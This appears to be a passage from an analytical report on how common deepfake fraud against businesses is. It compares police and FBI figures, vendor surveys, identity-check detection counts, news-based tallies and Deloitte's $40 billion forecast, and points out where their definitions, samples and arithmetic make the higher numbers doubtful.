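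The legislator who asked for the police figures had cited a study in which deepfake scams in Hong Kong increased tenfold in the first quarter of 2024. Police received one case in that quarter. The study probably counted something else, such as fake faces flagged by identity checks, most of which would never be reported to police. Police had also found or received reports of 21 deepfake videos of officials and celebrities online, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

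The Hong Kong count, like the FBI's, misses any fraud that nobody reports or in which nobody recognises the fake. A cloned voice on the phone is the fake most likely to be missed. Neighbouring Macau had no reported cases of deepfake fraud or extortion by February 2025, according to the Macau Daily Times' *Authorities deny deepfake fraud or extortion cases* (2025), but Macau is so small that this is weak evidence about the risk elsewhere.

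### Banks and insurers

UK Finance, the trade association for British banks, has published separate figures for CEO fraud. This category is closer to deepfake fraud than business email compromise (BEC), which is broader. But it groups cases by whom the fraudster impersonated, so it counts emails and cloned voices together. A rise in the figures would show that executive impersonation was growing, but not why.

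Insurers can calculate a rate more easily than the police can, because they know how many companies they cover. If an insurer has 50,000 business clients and pays five deepfake claims in a year, the rate is one in 10,000. An insurer also has a financial reason to check the client's story. But its clients may not be typical, and its count would miss losses too small to claim for. It would also have to label deepfake claims separately from other fraudulent transfers. Euler Hermes described a single claim from the 2019 voice fraud and did not indicate how many of its clients had faced the same thing.

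## Vendor surveys and Deloitte's $40 billion forecast

Companies that sell protection against deepfakes publish much higher figures than the police do. In September 2026 Pindrop, whose software detects synthetic voices and video, announced that 74% of security leaders at large American companies "have encountered or suspect a deepfake attack in the past year". The sample was 250 people at companies with at least 1,000 employees, according to Pindrop's press release, which IT Business Net reprinted as *Deepfakes Are Hitting the Enterprise, but 90% Lack Purpose-Built Defenses* (2026).

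### Surveys of managers

The 74% covers companies that "encountered or suspect" a deepfake, so it combines proven fakes with suspicions such as an odd-sounding phone call. The release doesn't separate the two or give the wording of the question, so the share of companies with a confirmed deepfake could be far below 74%. The attacks also may not have involved an executive or a payment, since Pindrop includes calls to IT help desks and fake job applicants among the threats it describes.

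One in four of the affected companies reported costs of $1 million or more from a single incident. These costs include repairs and staff time as well as direct losses. Almost half (49%) of the affected companies also suffered a follow-on attack such as ransomware, which is expensive to clean up. *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one* (Pogorelec, 2026) lists stolen funds as one of several consequences, along with data breaches and lost revenue. *Deepfakes Are Becoming a Costly Reality for Businesses, Report Warns* (Palmer, 2026) describes the costs as "losses of over $1m", which most readers would take to mean money sent to criminals.

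If 74% of the 250 companies were affected and a quarter of those had costs of at least $1 million, about 46 companies had combined costs of at least $46 million. The FBI's total for AI-related business email compromise (BEC) for all of 2025 was $30.3 million. Under-reporting may explain part of the difference, but the survey's broad definition of cost and its inclusion of suspected cases probably explain more.

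An older survey still in circulation comes from Medius, which sells invoice-processing software. In 2024 Medius hired the research company Censuswide to survey 1,533 senior finance executives, two thirds of them in the United States and the rest in Britain. Medius' *An Accounting of Financial Professionals* (2024) reports that 53% had been targets of attempted deepfake scams and that 43% "admit they have ultimately fallen victim to an attack".

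The 43% could be a share of all the executives or only of those targeted. Security Boulevard's *AI-Powered Deepfake Scams Wreak Havoc on Businesses* (2024) takes it as a share of those targeted, which would make about 350 victims. If it is a share of all the executives, there were about 660 victims, or four in five of those targeted. Both numbers are hard to believe when the FBI received 135 AI-related BEC complaints nationwide in 2025. The Medius report sets no time limit on the deepfake attacks, and "fallen victim" may not mean that anyone sent money, but these points only partly explain the gap.

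Other answers in the survey also look doubtful. The executives reported an average of 13 attempted invoice frauds in the past year and nine successful ones, a surprisingly high success rate. Almost half of the American respondents considered themselves experts on deepfakes.

The results changed as other publications repeated them. Cybersecurity Dive reported 53% of finance professionals as just over half of businesses. The CFO's *Would you fall foul to a $25 million deepfake fraud?* (2024) gives the share targeted as 64%, and ITPro's *Financial services workers are facing a wave of deepfake scams* gives it as nearly two thirds. Those figures may cover only the British respondents, although The CFO attributes them to both countries. Gregory (2025), writing for IBM, cites the survey as evidence that deepfake schemes are "becoming increasingly common", but a single survey can't show an increase.

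Regula, which makes forensic devices and identity-verification software, does have two surveys that can be compared. Sapio Research conducted the later one for Regula in August 2024, questioning 575 business decision-makers in five countries. Regula's *Deepfake Fraud Doubles Down* (2024) reports that 49% of companies had encountered video deepfakes, up from 29% in 2022. The earlier survey covered eight countries, including Britain, France, Australia and Turkey, which the later one left out. Regula says it aligned the two samples and that this changed the 2024 result by only one percentage point. The rise may therefore be real, though managers had also heard much more about deepfakes by 2024. Fake or altered documents were more common than video deepfakes, at 58%.

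Regula's cost figures are weaker. The average of nearly $450,000 per company is not just stolen money. In *The Impact of Deepfake Fraud*, Patishman (2024), a Regula executive, lists the top three expenses as reputational damage, business disruption and fines. He also writes that no respondents reported zero loss, but Regula's *Deepfake Fraud Costs the Financial Sector an Average of $600,000* (2024) says 6% had avoided losses. In the same release, Regula claims that costs almost doubled in two years, but it compares the 2024 cost of deepfakes with the 2022 cost of all identity fraud.

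Surveys by other organisations give very different answers. Marshall, in *Study* (June 2024), reported that one in ten business leaders said their company had faced attempted deepfake fraud. The consultancy Deloitte polled executives watching one of its webcasts that May, and Deloitte's *Half of Executives Expect More Deepfake Attacks on Financial and Accounting Data* (2024) says about 26% reported at least one incident in the past year. A 2025 release from the email security company IRONSCALES, reposted by AM 920 The Answer, gives a figure of 85%, but it counts email-based fakes and manipulated still images.

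Gartner, which sells research and advice rather than detection software, surveyed 302 cybersecurity leaders in 2025. *Why CIOs Can’t Ignore the Rising Tide of Deepfake Attacks* (2025) reports that 43% had experienced at least one deepfake incident on an audio call and 37% on a video call.

| Survey | Respondents | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marshall, 2024 | Business leaders | Attempted deepfake fraud | 10% |
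| Deloitte, 2024 | Executives at a webcast | Deepfake financial fraud incident | 26% |
| Regula, 2024 | Managers in five countries | Video deepfake | 49% |
| Medius, 2024 | Finance executives, US and UK | Attempted deepfake scam | 53% |
| Gartner, 2025 | Cybersecurity leaders | Deepfake on an audio call | 43% |
| AM 920 The Answer (IRONSCALES), 2025 | Survey respondents | Any deepfake-related incident | 85% |
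| IT Business Net (Pindrop), 2026 | US security leaders | Encountered or suspected attack | 74% |

The four surveys from 2024 range from 10% to 53%. Fraud can't have varied that much within a few months, so most of the spread must come from who answered and what counted as an incident. Picking one result from 2024 and another from 2026 could produce almost any trend. Gartner's surveys come closest to a repeated measurement by an organisation that doesn't sell detectors, and they show no rise. *Nearly half of CISOs have been hit by AI deepfake voice calls* (Kobie, 2026) gives the 2026 figure as 41%, two points lower than the year before, though Gartner may have changed the question.

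### Fakes in identity checks and phone calls

Companies that sell checks of identity documents, faces or voices also publish counts of the fakes their systems flag. The most quoted count comes from Entrust's *Deepfake Attacks Strike Every Five Minutes* (2024). Entrust's software checks customers who open accounts online, for instance by comparing a photo of a passport with a selfie or short video. A fraudster can submit a computer-generated face instead of their own. Between September 2023 and August 2024, Entrust detected one such deepfake every five minutes on average, or about 105,000 in total, among millions of checks in 195 countries.

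These are attempts that Entrust flagged, and one persistent fraudster can account for many of them. Infosecurity Magazine's *One Deepfake Digital Identity Attack Strikes Every Five Minutes* reports that deepfakes made up 24% of fraudulent attempts to pass checks that ask the user to move, so they are a real problem for banks and cryptocurrency exchanges. But like the fake identity documents in FinCEN's alert, these attempts are a different kind of fraud from executive impersonation.

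In September 2025, an article in the Macau Daily Times described more than 105,000 deepfake attacks in which criminals impersonated chief executives, managers or family members, according to the summary in an incident database run by the OECD (2025). That number is probably Entrust's count of false customers, relabelled as impersonations of bosses and relatives, because Entrust's rate of one attack every five minutes comes to 105,120 a year.

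Entrust's latest report, *The Professionalization of Fraud*, counts one deepfake every three minutes in the year to August 2026, up 165% on the year before. That is about 175,000 detections, which implies about 66,000 the previous year. The earlier rate of one every five minutes equals about 105,000 a year, so detections would have fallen by more than a third before rising steeply. Entrust may have changed its method or its mix of customers, but either change would make the published growth rates hard to interpret. Financial services accounted for 93.5% of the latest detections.

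Entrust also reports that detections in the Americas grew by 2,200%, to 23 times the previous year's number. Europe had the largest share of the 175,000 detections, so the Americas had fewer than half. That means the Americas had at most about 3,800 the year before, or roughly ten a day across two continents. The increase is large in absolute terms too, but the percentage is so high mostly because there were few detections to begin with.

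Pindrop says AI-driven attacks increased by 1,680% between the last quarter of 2024 and June 2026, but it doesn't give the number at either end. The increase could have been from 5 attacks to 89 or from 5,000 to 89,000. An earlier Pindrop figure, a rise of 756% in a year, combines deepfakes with replayed recordings of voices on company phone calls. Pindrop acknowledges in a heading of its *2025 Voice Intelligence and Security Report* (2025) that not all synthetic voices or replays are malicious.

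Some forecasts simply extend such growth. Security Management's *Deepfake Identity Fraud Poised to Increase Nearly 500 Percent in 2026* (2026) reports that Shufti, another identity company, projects a sixfold rise in a single year. Like Entrust's count, the projection covers identity fraud in general, including document deepfakes.

### Tallies of news reports

Resemble AI, which sells both voice cloning and deepfake detection, compiles deepfake incidents from the news. It counted 1,567 incidents in 3,253 stories for 2025, according to SecurityBrief US. Most did not involve companies losing money, and a fifth involved sexual images made without consent or images of child abuse. Resemble AI's *2025 Deepfake Threat Report* lists 41 cases of corporate fraud, with $74.9 million in documented losses.

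This tally is closer to the subject than most vendor figures because it separates companies from consumers and counts publicly described incidents. But 71% of the 41 cases had no reported damage, so the $74.9 million comes from about a dozen cases, and one of them accounts for $35 million. Thieves stole the same sum in the 2020 voice fraud against a Japanese company's Hong Kong branch. The match may be a coincidence, but a tally built on news stories can easily include an old case that a journalist has retold.

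Resemble AI's totals are also inconsistent. The company puts documented losses from deepfake fraud at $1.28 billion, but its figure for consumer fraud alone is $1.34 billion. Its *Q3 2025 Deepfake Report* (2025) counted 2,031 verified cases in one quarter, more than the company later gave for the whole year. The annual count might be lower because the company removed duplicates, in which case the quarterly report's "unprecedented surge" came partly from counting the same incidents more than once.

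Resemble AI projected that losses would grow 4.5-fold in 2026, to $5.8 billion, according to a summary titled *Deepfake Threat Report*. It counted 821 attacks in the first half of the year, according to Tom's Guide's *Researchers tracked 821 deepfake attacks*. At that pace, 2026 would have about 5% more incidents than 2025, so the average loss would have to more than quadruple to reach the projection.

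Other circulating figures have little connection to any count. The Medius report states that 37% of organisations worldwide have experienced a deepfake voice fraud attempt, but names no source. The figure probably comes from Regula's 2022 survey, which had the same percentage for audio deepfakes. IBM's *How a new wave of deepfake-driven cyber crime targets businesses* puts the expected global cost of deepfake fraud in 2024 at $1 trillion, almost 800 times the documented losses in Resemble AI's headline for 2025.

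### The vendors' reply and a sceptic's figures

Vendors can reasonably argue that police figures miss most attempts. When software rejects a fake face or an employee hangs up on a fake boss, the company has lost no money and has little reason to file a complaint. The vendor may be the only outsider who knows. The attempts on Ferrari and WPP became public through leaks, and many others must have stayed private.

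This is a good argument about attempts, but vendors also apply it to losses. *Deepfakes Were an Enterprise Tech Problem; Now They Are Everyone’s Problem*, a Resemble AI press release carried by KBEW 98 Country, notes that most incidents have no disclosed loss figure and infers that the true cost is probably much higher. Some companies do hide their losses, but others have none to disclose because the fraud failed, as at Ferrari and WPP. We don't know how many belong to each group, so we can't use the missing figures to estimate a total.

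Baptiste Collot, the chief executive of Trustpair, argues in *Are deepfake fraud risks overhyped?* (Security Magazine, July 2024) that companies should worry more about BEC than deepfakes, because fraudsters use BEC scams (31%) and hacking (31%) more often than deepfakes (11%). He expects email to remain the greater danger because most employees wouldn't share payment details or authorise a transfer on a video call.

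Collot has a commercial interest too, as a rival vendor. Trustpair sells software that prevents payment fraud, and his main recommendation is software that confirms a payment is going to the right company's bank account. Such a check could still stop a fraud whether the payment order came by email or from a deepfake.

His percentages are no better documented than those he is answering. The article doesn't name the survey behind them or explain whether they are shares of frauds or of companies. If they are right, deepfakes are about a third as common as BEC scams, but only one in 183 BEC complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI. The FBI data would give a sceptic a much stronger case. Collot also writes that BEC attacks rose by 1,760% in a year, mostly because of generative AI, but BEC complaints to the FBI stayed between 21,000 and 22,000 a year from 2022 to 2024.

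The argument about video calls is only partly right, because a deepfake call can make later messages more persuasive, as it did at Arup.

### What Deloitte forecast

The largest widely quoted figure is a 2024 forecast from Deloitte's Center for Financial Services. Lalchand, Srinivas and colleagues predict in *Generative AI is expected to magnify the risk of deepfakes* that generative AI could push annual fraud losses in the United States from $12.3 billion in 2023 to $40 billion in 2027. The 2023 figure covers fraud losses in general, not just those caused by AI.

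Deloitte's forecast starts from the 26 types of fraud that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center tracks. All the losses reported to the centre in 2023 came to about $12.5 billion, so the forecast's base is close to the cost of all reported internet crime, including romance scams, fake investments and ordinary business email compromise. Fraudsters could have committed most of these crimes without AI, so the base is almost certainly higher than what AI-enabled fraud cost that year.

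Deloitte gave each type of fraud a "generative AI fraud risk" score, then assigned it growth rates under conservative, base and aggressive scenarios for AI adoption. Deloitte based the rates on historical trends and its own fraud specialists' judgement. The article doesn't include the scores or the rates, so an outsider can't recalculate the result. In the conclusion, Deloitte writes that fraud could cost "as much as" $40 billion, which suggests that the figure is the top of a range.

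The stated annual growth rate of 32% doesn't quite match the endpoints. Growing from $12.3 billion to $40 billion in four years takes 34.3% a year, because (40 / 12.3)^(1/4) is about 1.343. At 32%, the 2027 total would be $37.3 billion. The difference may be due to rounding, and it matters little for 2025, the halfway point:

| Losses in 2025 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Deloitte's path, from its endpoints | $22.2 billion |
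| Deloitte's path, at 32% a year | $21.4 billion |
| All losses reported to the FBI | $20.9 billion |
| AI-related losses reported to the FBI | $0.9 billion |

Deloitte's forecast has so far been within 6% of losses from all reported internet crime. Those losses would have to grow by about 38% a year to reach $40 billion in 2027, and they grew by 26% in 2025. The forecast is about 25 times too high for AI fraud alone, based on the FBI's count.

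Reported losses rose by about $8.4 billion between 2023 and 2025. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2023, the $893 million reported in 2025 would explain only about a tenth of that rise. AI could still be driving the overall increase without victims noticing, but it would have to be present in a great many complaints that don't mention it. The accuracy of the total is not evidence of this, since fraud can grow for other reasons.

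The part of the forecast closest to executive impersonation looks less accurate so far. Lalchand and colleagues estimate that generative AI email fraud could cost $11.5 billion by 2027 in their aggressive scenario, which is not a central estimate. All business email compromise losses reported to the FBI came to $3.05 billion in 2025, barely more than in 2023, and would have to almost quadruple in two years to reach Deloitte's figure.

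Nobody appears to have published a detailed critique of the forecast, or a defence beyond Deloitte's short note on method. Most who cite it repeat the total but misstate what it measures. Deloitte made this error easy by putting deepfakes in its headline and opening with the Arup fraud. Quartz described the $12.3 billion as banking losses from fraud. DuckDuckGoose, which sells deepfake detection, says in *Deepfake Scams Are Reshaping Financial Crime* that "deepfake-enabled financial crime" is growing by 32% a year from $12.3 billion in 2023. That year, the FBI was not yet recording which complaints mentioned AI.
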